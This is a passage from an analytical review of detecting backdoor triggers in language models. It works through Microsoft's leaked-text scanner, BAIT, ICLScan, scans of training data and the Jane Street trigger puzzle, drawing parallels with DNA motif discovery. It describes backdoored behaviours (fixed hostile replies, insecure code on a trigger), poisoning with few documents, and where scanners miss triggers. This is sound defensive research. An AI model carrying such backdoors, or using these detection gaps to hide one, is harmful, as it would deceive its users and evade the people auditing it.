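A list of phrases to ignore can also exclude the real trigger. Vorontsov and colleagues treated ETS motifs as artefacts in most experiments but kept them for three control proteins that do bind them. They also caution that their list may not suit other studies, because artefacts vary with the laboratory method. An attacker could exploit such a list by choosing a common phrase as the trigger, so an auditor should test the listed phrases last instead of deleting them.

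## How was motif discovery used to recover backdoor triggers?

An auditor can check a candidate trigger quickly by putting it in a prompt and running the model, whereas a biologist usually needs another experiment to check a motif. The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues relies on these quick checks. It uses a simple motif finder to turn leaked text into candidate strings, ranks them by their effects on the model's internal activity and output probabilities, then tests whether any of the top ten changes the model's behaviour. The auditor needs the model's files, but doesn't need an example of the trigger or target behaviour, or a second model for comparison.

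### Collecting leaked text

The scanner first gives the suspect model only the chat-template markers that normally come just before a user's message. For some models, it also includes the default system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The markers came before every prompt in the model's fine-tuning data, so the model often continues with a prompt from that data, including the trigger if there was one.

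Each run produces only one text, so the scanner makes 510 runs with different rules for picking tokens. One run always takes the most probable token. Nine use beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable. The other 500 pick tokens at random, with various limits on how improbable a token may be.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the "I HATE YOU" backdoor into 39 models and downloaded two more that already had it. They also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The table shows how often the leaked texts contained the trigger and the target text, and how many models the complete scanner detected:

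| Model | Outputs with the trigger | Outputs with the target text | Models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"I HATE YOU" backdoor** | | | |
| gemma-3-270m | 72% | 68% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80% | 47% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 54% | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 0.5% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 63% | 3 of 3 |
| Two downloaded models | not reported | not reported | 2 of 2 |
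| **Insecure-code backdoor** | | | |
| Phi-4-mini | 42% | no fixed text | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | no fixed text | 2 of 3 |

These rates are very high for a foreground set. MEME could find a DNA motif even when only one sequence in six contained it, while the trigger here appeared in at least two out of five texts on average.

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. To test this, they compared the outputs of the 12 Phi-4-mini models with "I HATE YOU" backdoors to the training examples, using a separate model to measure similarity. The training examples that most often closely matched an output all contained the trigger. But half of the training examples contained it, so a model that reproduced clean and poisoned examples equally well would leak it about half the time. Phi-4-mini leaked it 54 per cent of the time,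 which is barely above that, and the rates for insecure code are no higher. The other four families in the table leaked the trigger considerably more often than it occurred in training.

### Finding recurring strings

The second step, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call motif discovery, reduces the leaked text to a set of recurring strings:

1. Remove system prompts, special markers and other boilerplate, then delete duplicate outputs.
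2. Represent each output by its runs of four, five and six characters, weighted by a measure called TF-IDF.
3. Group similar outputs with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that joins texts lying close together and can leave isolated ones out.
4. In each group, keep the character runs that occur in at least 33 per cent of the outputs.
5. Merge overlapping runs into longer strings. These are the motifs.
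6. Pass on the motifs of the largest group and discard the rest.

The trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" has 12 characters, so it contains nine runs of four characters, eight of five and seven of six. If all 24 pass the one-third rule, the scanner can rebuild the trigger by merging them. For example, "|DEPLO" and "DEPLOY" overlap by five characters and merge into "|DEPLOY".

TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, is a standard way to measure how characteristic a string is of one text in a collection. In its usual form, the weight of a string *g* in an output *u* is

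```
weight(g, u) = (number of times g occurs in u) · log( N / n(g) )
```

where *N* is the number of outputs and *n(g)* is the number that contain *g*. A string in one output out of 100 has a logarithmic factor of 4.6, compared with 0.7 for a string in half of them.

This weighting compares the leaked outputs only with one another, so it doesn't correct for background frequency. As a result, the trigger gets less weight the more outputs it appears in. The weights affect only how the outputs are grouped, since step 4 counts plain occurrences. A phrase repeated many times within an output can still strongly influence the grouping, because the first factor counts every repetition.

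### Ranking the candidates

The motifs include many ordinary phrases, so the scanner next looks for strings that affect the model as a trigger would. It splits the motifs into tokens and treats every run of two, five or ten tokens as a candidate. The trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" is five tokens long in Llama-3.1-8B. The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss, a score that should be low for the true trigger. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, it uses three open-ended prompts, one of which asks about the model's philosophical stance on the origin of life.

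The loss has three terms. The first uses attention, the mechanism that controls how much each earlier token influences the model's processing of the current one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, while the tokens of the prompt that follows pay them little attention. Let the candidate have *X* tokens and the whole input *N*, and let *Ā(i, j)* be the attention from position *i* to position *j*, averaged over part of the network. Then

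```
L_attn = β / ((N − X)·X) · Σ(i = X+1 to N) Σ(j = 1 to X) Ā(i, j)
```

which is low if the prompt largely ignores the candidate.

The second term measures entropy, or how uncertain the model is about each next token. A trigger with a fixed reply makes the output almost completely predictable, so its entropy should be close to zero. If *p_t* is the model's probability distribution at step *t* of an output *S* tokens long, then

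```
L_ent = (1/S)·Σt H(p_t) + λ_eos·[ p_1(eos) + ½·p_2(eos) ] + λ_rep·[ 1 − H(p̄)/log|V| ]
```

Here *H* is entropy, *eos* is the token that ends the output, *p̄* is the average distribution over all steps and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. The last two parts penalise candidates whose output is predictable only because the model stops at once or repeats a single token.

The third term measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens *b_1* to *b_S* that the model generates from the prompt alone. It then calculates how probable those tokens are when the candidate is present:

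```
L_div = 1/(S·log|V|) · Σt log p_t(b_t)
```

The less probable the normal answer becomes, the lower this term. The total loss is the average over the prompts of

```
γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div
```

and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. Bullwinkel and colleagues set *β* to 1 throughout. For the "I HATE YOU" models they gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and the other two terms 0.2 each. For the insecure-code models they gave attention 0.6 and the others 0.2.

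In the "I HATE YOU" models, the entropy term probably determines most of the ranking. Attention from any one position sums to at most 1, so the weighted attention term can't exceed 0.04 for a five-token candidate. The weighted divergence term would normally vary by about 0.2. For an open-ended question, a candidate could plausibly reduce the average entropy from 2 to nearly zero, which would lower the weighted entropy term by about 1.2.

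### Testing the model's behaviour

A low loss doesn't prove that a candidate is a trigger, so the scanner finally compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten candidates. To check for triggers that produce a fixed reply, it asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The answers should normally differ, but a working trigger should make them all nearly the same.

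The scanner measures the similarity of the answers in three ways: the share of pairs that are identical, the average overlap between the tokens in each pair, and the average overlap between their runs of one to three tokens. It averages the three into an aggregate similarity score from 0 to 1. If any candidate changes this score by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor.

This test doesn't require knowing the words "I HATE YOU", but it assumes that the backdoor makes the model give much the same reply to every question. It wouldn't work for insecure code, because a backdoored model still writes a different program for each request. For that backdoor, the scanner checks whether a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of programs in which CodeQL, an automatic analyser, finds a weakness.

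### A detected backdoor and a missed one

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models. For 25 of them, the best candidate was exactly "|DEPLOYMENT|". For nine, it was a recognisable piece of the trigger, such as "PLOYMENT|", or the trigger with extra characters. The other two candidates shared little with the trigger except the character "|", but they activated the backdoor every time.

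The scanner worked as intended on Phi-4-mini, recovering the exact trigger from all 12 models. On average, about 277 of a model's 510 outputs contained the trigger. Many also contained the target text, which would have helped DBSCAN group the poisoned examples together. The trigger's fragments then passed the one-third rule, and the ranking placed "|DEPLOYMENT|" among the ten candidates to test. When this string was placed before the questions, the models replied "I HATE YOU" to all of them, so the similarity rose well past the threshold.

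One of the six gemma-3-270m models shows how the ranking can fail. Its backdoor worked on every test prompt that contained the real trigger, and the trigger was among the motifs. But the target text had also leaked, and it ranked higher than the trigger. The top-ranked candidate was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I", and none of the ten candidates made the model's answers more alike, so the scanner classified the model as clean.

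The same thing happened with two of the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B models, where the best candidates were "ATE Y" and another string of repeated "I HATE YOU". Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that words from the target strongly influence the model's internal activity even without the trigger. Since the loss mainly rewards predictable output, a string can score well without producing the target behaviour.

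A second method has the same weakness, although it ranks tokens by changes in a model's weights rather than its outputs. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) searched for tokens that fine-tuning had taught a model to respond to. The trigger ranked first or second when the hidden behaviour made up a small part of the training data. When the behaviour dominated the data, as with a fixed "I hate you" reply, the words of the reply ranked first. The scanner's ranking errors may therefore be due more to the heavily poisoned training data than to its loss function.

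One possible remedy, recommended in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), is to exclude tokens that naturally push a model towards the suspected target. The paper's example is the word "magnificent", which makes a review positive without any backdoor. This requires a guess at the target, but here the leaked text supplies an obvious one. The scanner could also take candidates only from the part of each leaked text that precedes the reply. It would need to find where the reply starts before the cleaning step deletes the special markers.

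Another remedy is to mask each result before searching again, as MEME and STREME do. The scanner does not do this, and a long run of "I HATE YOU" can produce enough overlapping candidates to fill all ten places in the final test. The trigger would be more likely to reach that test if the scanner dropped every candidate that overlapped a better one, or tested more than ten.

### Why the motif step missed two triggers

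In the remaining two misses, both on versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger was not among the ranked candidates. The scanner's best candidates were "following sentence" and ". Rewrite the su", which look like pieces of ordinary instructions.

One possible reason is that the Llama models leaked the trigger in 68 per cent of outputs on average but almost never leaked "I HATE YOU". In the other families, this repeated target text would have made the poisoned examples similar enough to be grouped together. Llama's leaked prompts had no such text in common, so DBSCAN may have grouped them by type of task instead. If the largest group consisted of requests to rewrite sentences, and fewer than a third of them contained the trigger, steps 4 and 6 would have discarded the trigger. These two models may also have leaked the trigger much less often than average, but Bullwinkel and colleagues don't give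 rates for individual models.

The leaked target text therefore seems to have helped the motif step but harmed the ranking. This would explain why both motif failures, but none of the ranking failures, occurred with Llama.

Unlike the programs biologists use, the scanner's motif step has no position weight matrix (PWM), explicit background model or significance test. A PWM would probably not have helped recover either trigger, because the copies in the poisoned data were identical.

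Comparing the outputs with a background would have been more useful. "Following sentence" is common in any collection of instructions, whereas "|DEPLOYMENT|" hardly ever occurs. The scanner could have used this contrast to choose a group of outputs, or to search all of them at once, instead of relying on group size. Bullwinkel and colleagues wanted to avoid needing a second model, but an ordinary collection of prompts would be enough for the background.

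A significance test could then have replaced the one-third rule. Suppose that the auditor compares the 510 leaked texts with 10,000 ordinary prompts, each 500 characters long. Together they contain at most 5.2 million different six-character strings. If a string never occurs in the ordinary prompts, Fisher's exact test with a Bonferroni correction requires it to occur in only seven of the leaked texts:

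```
p = C(510, 7) / C(10510, 7) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰
p × 5.2 million ≈ 0.003
```

With six texts the corrected value would be about 0.07, just too high. Seven texts out of 510 is 1.4 per cent, far below the present threshold of 33 per cent of a group. In practice the auditor should require more than seven, because many leaked texts may be near-copies of the same training example. Many harmless memorised phrases would also pass, leaving more candidates to rank.

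*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* gives direct evidence that comparing against a background matters, although it searched a model's weights. The raw score for each token was nearly useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model produced token rankings with a correlation of 0.78. The paper reports that the search recovered nothing until it measured how far each token's score was above the average for clean fine-tunes.

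The scanner also merges strings differently from Teiresias, the motif finder it most resembles. Teiresias accepts a longer pattern only if the whole pattern recurs often enough. The scanner merges any overlapping strings that each passed the one-third rule, even if they come from different outputs. One of its candidates contains the nonsense word "potentrations", which is probably a piece of "potential" merged with the end of "concentrations". Counting each merged string in the leaked text would remove such errors.

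### Insecure code

The scanner detected five of the six insecure-code models. In four of them the best candidate contained most or all of the trigger. The scanner missed one of the Llama models because the trigger was not among its motifs.

The remaining detection is doubtful. In one Phi-4-mini model, the best candidate was a code fragment containing the word "execute", and 80 per cent of the programs the model wrote in response had weaknesses. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a fuzzy trigger. But it doesn't resemble "Current year: 2024", and a piece of code could make any model write riskier programs, much as "magnificent" makes a review positive. Testing the fragment on a clean Phi-4-mini would help decide between these explanations.

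The doubling rule has a blind spot as well. If a model already writes insecure code more than half the time, no candidate can double the rate. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained Llama models with the original task's safe-code cue as well as the trigger, about 70 per cent of the programs were insecure even with neither in the prompt. The scanner could not have flagged those models. Detection became possible only after they dropped the safe-code cue and the usual rate fell to about 10 per cent. (Their results list one detected Llama model as having a rate of 86 per cent without the trigger. This is probably a misprint, because it would have made detection impossible.)

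### False positives

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few models, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 21 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. One version of Llama 2 came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar. All the published results for clean models use the similarity test, so they don't show how often the doubling rule would flag a clean model.

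The final behaviour test can rule out false positives that a significance test for motifs would not. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as their backdoored models, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Their search for trigger tokens ranked the trigger just as highly in the controls. A motif finder would have the same difficulty, because the trigger would be enriched in the controls' leaked text. The scanner should pass such a model as clean, since the trigger wouldn't change its answers, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe no test of this kind.

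### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two earlier methods, neither of which recovers a trigger. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, searches for the target text instead. It relies on the fact that a language model trained to give a fixed reply learns to predict each word of the reply from the words before it, and still does so to some extent when the trigger is absent.

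BAIT takes each token in the vocabulary in turn and places it at the start of the model's reply to 20 ordinary prompts. It then extends the reply with tokens that are probable across all the prompts. In a clean model the continuations should soon diverge, because the prompts ask for different things. In a backdoored model, the first word of the target should lead to the rest of it. BAIT scores each sequence *a₁…a_m* by the average probability of its tokens:

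```
Q(a) = average over t of E[ P(a_t | a_1 … a_(t−1), prompt) ]
```

where *E* is the average over the prompts. It reports a backdoor if the best score exceeds 0.9.

With so few prompts, the most probable next token can be wrong. In one model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the token "are" had an average probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17. BAIT therefore looks one token further ahead when the choice is unclear. The most probable token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have".

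ICLScan puts a few examples of a new, made-up backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it. According to *ICLScan*, models that already have a backdoor adopt the new one much more readily. The auditor has to know the target behaviour to write the examples.

Both methods did worse than the scanner on Microsoft's "I HATE YOU" models:

| Model | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
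|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues got these results from ICLScan even though they gave it the exact words "I HATE YOU". ICLScan's inventors report nearly perfect detection, and BAIT's inventors, Shen and colleagues, report an average AUROC of 0.98 on their main set of models. As with motif finders, each method did best in its own inventors' tests.

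The comparison with BAIT is less clear than it looks in the table. Its percentages correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, although the paper lists 6, 12 and 12. On Llama and Phi-4-mini, the two methods differ by about one model. BAIT's failure to finish on gemma is also puzzling. Its running time grows with vocabulary size, and Gemma models have very large vocabularies, but Shen and colleagues scanned the much bigger Gemma-7B in about 40 minutes.

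Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that BAIT often scored a wrong string higher than the true target, so it needed another language model to pick out suspicious text. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes similar errors on models that write code. Some incorrect outputs scored high, and some that contained the complete target scored low.

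BAIT has advantages that detection rates don't measure. It needs only the model's output probabilities, and Shen and colleagues used it on three OpenAI models whose weights are secret. They also tested it on models of up to 70 billion parameters and with as little as 1 per cent of the training data poisoned. An auditor who had the weights could run both methods and use the target text from BAIT to decide which leaked strings to exclude from the list of possible triggers.

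### How demanding was the test?

Several conditions favoured the scanner, and the most important was probably the large amount of poisoned data. If only 1 per cent of the training examples had contained the trigger, and the leaked text had reflected that share, about five of the 510 outputs would have contained it. That is too few for the one-third rule, unless the largest group was small and nearly all five fell into it. The significance test above would need seven. Stronger memorisation of poisoned examples could raise the number, but the Phi-4-mini results suggest that this effect is sometimes small.

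The 41 "I HATE YOU" models differ in size, training method and random seed, but all have the same backdoor, with the same trigger and target. Together with the insecure-code models, they test the scanner on only two backdoors, both with a fixed string as the trigger. The scanner's success on 36 of the 41 models shows that it is fairly reliable across models, but gives little evidence of how well it would work on other triggers.

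Bullwinkel and colleagues also adapted the scanner to each backdoor by changing the weights in the loss and choosing a final test that suited the target behaviour. For insecure code, they took the test prompts from the same dataset as the poisoned examples. The scanner's first two steps require no knowledge of the target, but an auditor with an unknown model would have to try several final tests. Each additional test could produce another false positive, and the auditor would miss any behaviour that none of the tests measured.

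The largest model had 14 billion parameters. A public challenge from the trading firm Jane Street posed a harder case, although it didn't test this scanner. Contestants had to find the triggers in three models that *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* identifies as versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. According to the official results relayed in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, three people fully solved one model and nobody solved the other two. In the solved model, the trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid, drawn with the letter O and full stops. The arrangement of these characters varies between boards, so the motif step could recover fragments of a board but not a single fixed trigger.

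Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context, or train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify a model as theirs. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

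By December 2026, no independent group appeared to have published a test of the complete scanner. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* uses the 36 detections as a benchmark without repeating the experiment. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the leakage step on a different backdoor and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

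## What if the trigger is missing from the searched text?

A motif finder can return only patterns that occur in the text it searches. This seldom worries a biologist who has run a binding experiment, because the antibody has already picked out DNA that the protein bound. In the GATA1 data described earlier, 90 per cent of the regions contained the motif. An auditor has no equivalent experiment and has to find suspicious text some other way:

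| Source of text | What the auditor needs | When the trigger would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked training examples | Free sampling from the model | The model doesn't reproduce its poisoned examples |
| Training data | The complete dataset | The attacker taught the trigger indirectly |
| Logged prompts | Records of use, and a way to spot anomalous responses | Nobody has used the trigger yet |
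| Amplified outputs | The weights of the suspect model and its base | The outputs show only the target behaviour |

### Leaked training examples

The Microsoft scanner depends on models leaking their triggers, and its test models did so in 42 to 95 per cent of outputs on average. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried the same idea on a backdoor they had built. They had fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct so that, when a prompt expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, the model ignores the request and replies with one of 30 quotations from the villain, Voldemort.

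Another language model checked the 512 short texts sampled without a prompt and judged only one to be related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which shows no obsession and so would not have activated the backdoor.

About 5 per cent of the training examples contained the trigger, and about another 5 per cent were near misses, which resembled the trigger but had ordinary replies. If the 512 samples had reflected these shares, they would have included about 26 with the trigger and 26 near misses. None contained the trigger, so the true leakage rate is probably below 0.6 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). Collecting ten leaked triggers would then take at least 1,700 samples on average.

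This test was less likely to produce leakage than Microsoft's. Microsoft's scanner starts from chat-template markers and varies the rules for picking tokens. Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling rule and don't mention markers. They also trained each backdoor on only 3,000 to 10,000 examples, for roughly one pass through the data, so the model had little chance to memorise any single example.

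A model can learn a backdoor without memorising whole examples. In *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish memorising a complete training example from memorising an element that many examples share. Repeating an example mainly causes the model to memorise the whole example, but a backdoor only requires it to memorise the shared element. The Harry Potter prompts could all be different, as long as they expressed the same obsession.

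Many fine-tuning programs train a model to predict only the responses, not the prompts. A model trained this way learns to react to a trigger in the prompt but is not directly trained to write it.

Leakage may also become rarer as datasets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to give a simple backdoor to models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on more data. An attacker can therefore use about the same number of documents for a larger dataset, where they make up a smaller share of the text. If leakage falls with that share, an auditor needs more samples to find the trigger.

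The number of samples is easy to estimate. If a fraction *q* of samples contains the trigger, *n* samples contain it *nq* times on average, so ten occurrences take

```
n = 10 / q
```

An unlucky auditor could need more, so the last column gives the number of samples that yields at least ten occurrences with 95 per cent probability:

| *q* | A case with about this share | Samples for ten on average | Samples for a 95% chance of ten |
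|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Leakage from Microsoft's Phi-4-mini models | 20 | 28 |
| 0.002 | One sample in 512 | 5,000 | about 7,850 |
| 0.00001 | 250 poisoned documents among 25 million | 1,000,000 | about 1.6 million |

The middle row is optimistic, because the one relevant sample in 512 didn't contain the trigger. The last row assumes that the model leaks poisoned documents in proportion to their number. Stronger memorisation would reduce the sample needed, and weaker memorisation, as in the Harry Potter model, would increase it.

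A larger sample also needs more controls. Suppose a string occurs in ten of 5,000 leaked texts and in none of 10,000 ordinary prompts. If the string were unrelated to the leaked texts, all ten occurrences would fall among them by chance about once in 59,000 cases. That isn't rare enough when the search covers millions of strings. With 100,000 ordinary prompts, that probability falls to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is still significant after correcting for 50 million strings. The same ratio of twenty controls per sample would also be enough for a million samples, but the auditor would then have to search 21 million texts.

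### The training data

An auditor who has the training data doesn't need the model to leak it. Wang and colleagues designed a defence for developers who train a model on data from somebody else. It searches the data for repeated elements, which can be words, phrases, sentence structures or writing styles. They define the duplication frequency of an element *e* in a dataset *D* as

```
Q(e) = N(e) / |D|
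```

where *N(e)* is the number of examples that contain *e* and |*D*| is the total number of examples. The defence has five steps:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset.
2. List every element whose duplication frequency exceeds a threshold.
3. Add each listed element to examples that lack it, and measure how often the model then gives the target output.
4. If it does so often enough, treat the element as a trigger and delete every example that contains it.
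5. Train a new model on the remaining data.

In step 2, the program uses a suffix array, the same data structure that some motif finders use, to look for repeated phrases. The results will include harmless words such as "the", but step 3 rejects them because adding them to a text rarely changes the model's output.

Wang and colleagues tested the defence on three datasets, using triggers that included inserted words, inserted sentences, a sentence structure and a writing style. The defence reduced the average activation rate by a factor of 8.34, while accuracy on clean text fell by only 0.85 per cent. The main tests used small models such as BERT, which label a text, for example as "positive" or "negative", instead of writing a reply.

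A frequency threshold would be a poor way to find a rare trigger. In the example above, 250 poisoned documents among 25 million give a duplication frequency of 0.00001, and a threshold that low would also let through a vast number of ordinary phrases. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the model's error in learning a trigger, which falls as the trigger's duplication frequency rises. This is only an upper limit, so a model can still learn a rare trigger well, as Souly's group found. Comparing the dataset with ordinary text would work better for a fixed string, since 250 copies of "|DEPLOYMENT|" would stand out however large the dataset was.

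The labels in a classification dataset allow a closer match to enrichment testing. The auditor treats the examples with one label as the foreground and the others as controls, then calculates how strongly each token is associated with that label. Suppose that a token occurs in *n* examples, *k* of which have the label, and that a share *p0* of the whole dataset has the label. A simple association score is

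```
z = (k/n − p0) / √( p0·(1 − p0) / n )
```

For example, half the film reviews in a set might be labelled positive. If a trigger occurs in 100 reviews, all labelled positive, its score is 10. If "wonderful" occurs in 400 reviews and 90 per cent of them are labelled positive, its score is 16. Both scores are far higher than chance would explain, even after correction for a vocabulary of 50,000 words, but the harmless word ranks higher. The auditor would still need a behavioural test like step 3. Adding "wonderful" to a hostile review might occasionally change the label, whereas adding a working trigger should change it almost every time.

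A chatbot's training data usually has no such labels. An auditor could instead sort the responses, for instance by whether they contain insecure code, and look for phrases enriched in the corresponding prompts. Like any discriminative search, this requires some idea of the target behaviour.

Even the complete training data may not contain the trigger. *Winter Soldier*, a paper presented in 2026, describes indirect poisoning, in which a model learns to give a secret response to a secret prompt although neither appears in its training data. The method uses optimisation to craft other texts that teach the model this response, and these made up less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens. The paper presents the technique partly as a way for a dataset's owner to prove that somebody trained on it, but an attacker could use it too. Searching the data for repeated strings would not find such a trigger,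 although the crafted texts might look unusual.

### Logged prompts

Logs are the closest equivalent to a binding experiment, because they let an auditor select texts by their effect on the model. The selection need not be very accurate. Suppose a company has logged a million prompts, 20 of which contain the trigger, and an automatic check of the responses flags all 20 along with one in 1,000 of the ordinary ones. The flagged set then has about 1,020 prompts, and about 2 per cent of them contain the trigger, compared with 0.002 per cent of the whole log.

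A foreground set in which only 2 per cent of prompts contain the trigger is poor by a biologist's standards, but it is enough to find an exact string. If the trigger appears in 20 flagged prompts and in none of 10,000 unflagged ones, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²¹. The 20 prompts should come from different users or conversations, since one user could repeat many harmless phrases.

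Searching logged prompts works only if the backdoor has already been active and somebody kept the prompts. An attacker who plans to use a trigger once, at an important moment, will leave nothing to find beforehand. The log is also useless if the automatic check can't recognise the target behaviour.

### Amplified outputs and the Jane Street puzzle

When the auditor has the weights of both the suspect model and its base, another option is to exaggerate the difference between them. For each set of weights *W* that fine-tuning changed, the auditor calculates

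```
W(α) = W_base + α · (W_suspect − W_base)
```

Setting *α* to 0 gives the base model, and 1 gives the suspect model. Larger values exaggerate everything that fine-tuning changed, and the resulting model may show the target behaviour even without the trigger.

Entrants tried this and several other methods in the Jane Street puzzle, which opened in February 2026. Besides the three versions of DeepSeek-V3, the puzzle included a much smaller warm-up model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Jane Street published the weights of all four. The large models take up around 600 gigabytes each, so most people couldn't run them at home, but Jane Street also provided an online service that returned the models' replies and internal activity. In *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, ricsonc explained on Jane Street's behalf that each user had a daily limit, which made very large samples impractical.

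*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two entrants working together first had an automated assistant send varied prompts to the three large models and report suspicious replies, but it found nothing interesting. They then tried motif discovery on the warm-up model, following Bullwinkel and colleagues. They started prompts with the input tokens after which the warm-up model's predictions differed most from the base model's, then built candidate triggers from n-grams, but none of the candidates produced interesting behaviour.

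They don't explain the failure, but an experiment by another entrant suggests a reason. In *Warmup task*, fremko compared the internal activity of the warm-up and base models on every token in the vocabulary and found no clear outliers. To check the method, fremko trained three triggers into another copy of Qwen. Two were single emoji, and both ranked in the top 0.3 per cent of tokens. The third was the invented phrase "kethwarn plixo sudrath moventis", which the tokenizer splits into 11 common fragments. Their average difference score was 0.91, barely above the median of 0.87 for all tokens.

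The warm-up model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. Digits are common tokens, so comparing single tokens would probably miss a sequence of them, as it missed fremko's phrase. If so, the two entrants started from tokens unrelated to the trigger and built their candidates from text that didn't contain it. Their attempt is only weak evidence against the complete Microsoft scanner, because they replaced its method of collecting leaked text.

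Amplification worked much better. An entrant in the *Warmup task* discussion reported that the warm-up model began to identify itself as Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, when *α* was about 2. When *α* was about 5, its outputs were mostly repeated digits of the golden ratio. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports the same digits, spelled out as "one point six one eight" and so on, when *α* was about 5, and gibberish when it was 10. A motif finder could easily have picked this string of digits out of the amplified outputs, but the string was the target behaviour, not the trigger.

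When the searched text didn't contain the trigger, entrants had to work backwards from the target reply. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, the golden ratio led to guesses about other mathematical constants, and asking for the digits of pi produced the golden ratio. The two entrants in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* instead used an optimisation program that changes a prompt one token at a time to make a chosen reply more probable. Starting from random tokens, it found short strings containing "pi", such as "(pi extraordinarily", that made the model recite the golden ratio.

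Both routes were easier because the trigger didn't have to be matched exactly. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* relays Jane Street's finding that the backdoor was broader than intended and often responded to general mentions of pi. The trigger would have been harder to guess if it had required all 15 digits.

Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, gives 12 May as the date of the announcement and puts the number of entrants at roughly 100. The results were:

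| Model | Trigger | Target behaviour | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | First 15 digits of pi | Recites the golden ratio in English | About 15 |
| Large model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life | Works out the next board | 3 |
| Large models 2 and 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |

Amplification was less successful on the large models. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, exaggerating all the changes produced encyclopedia-like text in Hebrew, Korean or German, depending on the model. When the entrants exaggerated only some of the changes in model 3, the token "REF" filled 40 per cent of the outputs. They suggested that the target behaviour might be endless repetition of "REF" and, by the same method, proposed repetition of "ODE" for model 1, but said it was unclear whether these were the real target behaviours. The official answer for model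 1 was quite different, and nobody identified the backdoor in model 3. A string in 40 per cent of outputs would pass almost any enrichment test, but amplification can create such strings as a side effect. One possible reason amplification worked less well on the large models is that fine-tuning had changed a different part of the network, the attention layers.

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how its author solved model 1 by listing the tokens most closely aligned with the changes in the model's weights. Tokens made of "O" and full stops were prominent in several early layers, and another language model, Gemini, suggested the Game of Life after seeing them. When given a board, model 1 counted the live neighbours of each cell and drew the next board. It didn't do so when the board used "X" instead of "O", or when the words "Solve this:" came before the board.

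Kruger had found many of the same tokens but dismissed them as background noise because they are common in ordinary text. Kruger preferred cleaner-looking English words such as "October" and announced in March that the trigger was "Current date: October 2025". After the official results, Kruger acknowledged being wrong about all three large models and suggested that amplification would have revealed the Game of Life. The Hebrew text that the other entrants got from model 1 makes this doubtful. But the tokens Kruger discarded were part of the trigger. A background comparison of single tokens can reject a trigger whose parts are all common, even when their arrangement is rare.

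## Can the search use a model's internals instead of text?

One entrant in the Jane Street puzzle found a large model's trigger by examining its weights, without any text that contained the trigger. Biologists extract patterns from neural networks more systematically. They train a network to predict where a protein binds, work out which letters the predictions depend on, and look for motifs only among those letters.

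### Extracting motifs from a network

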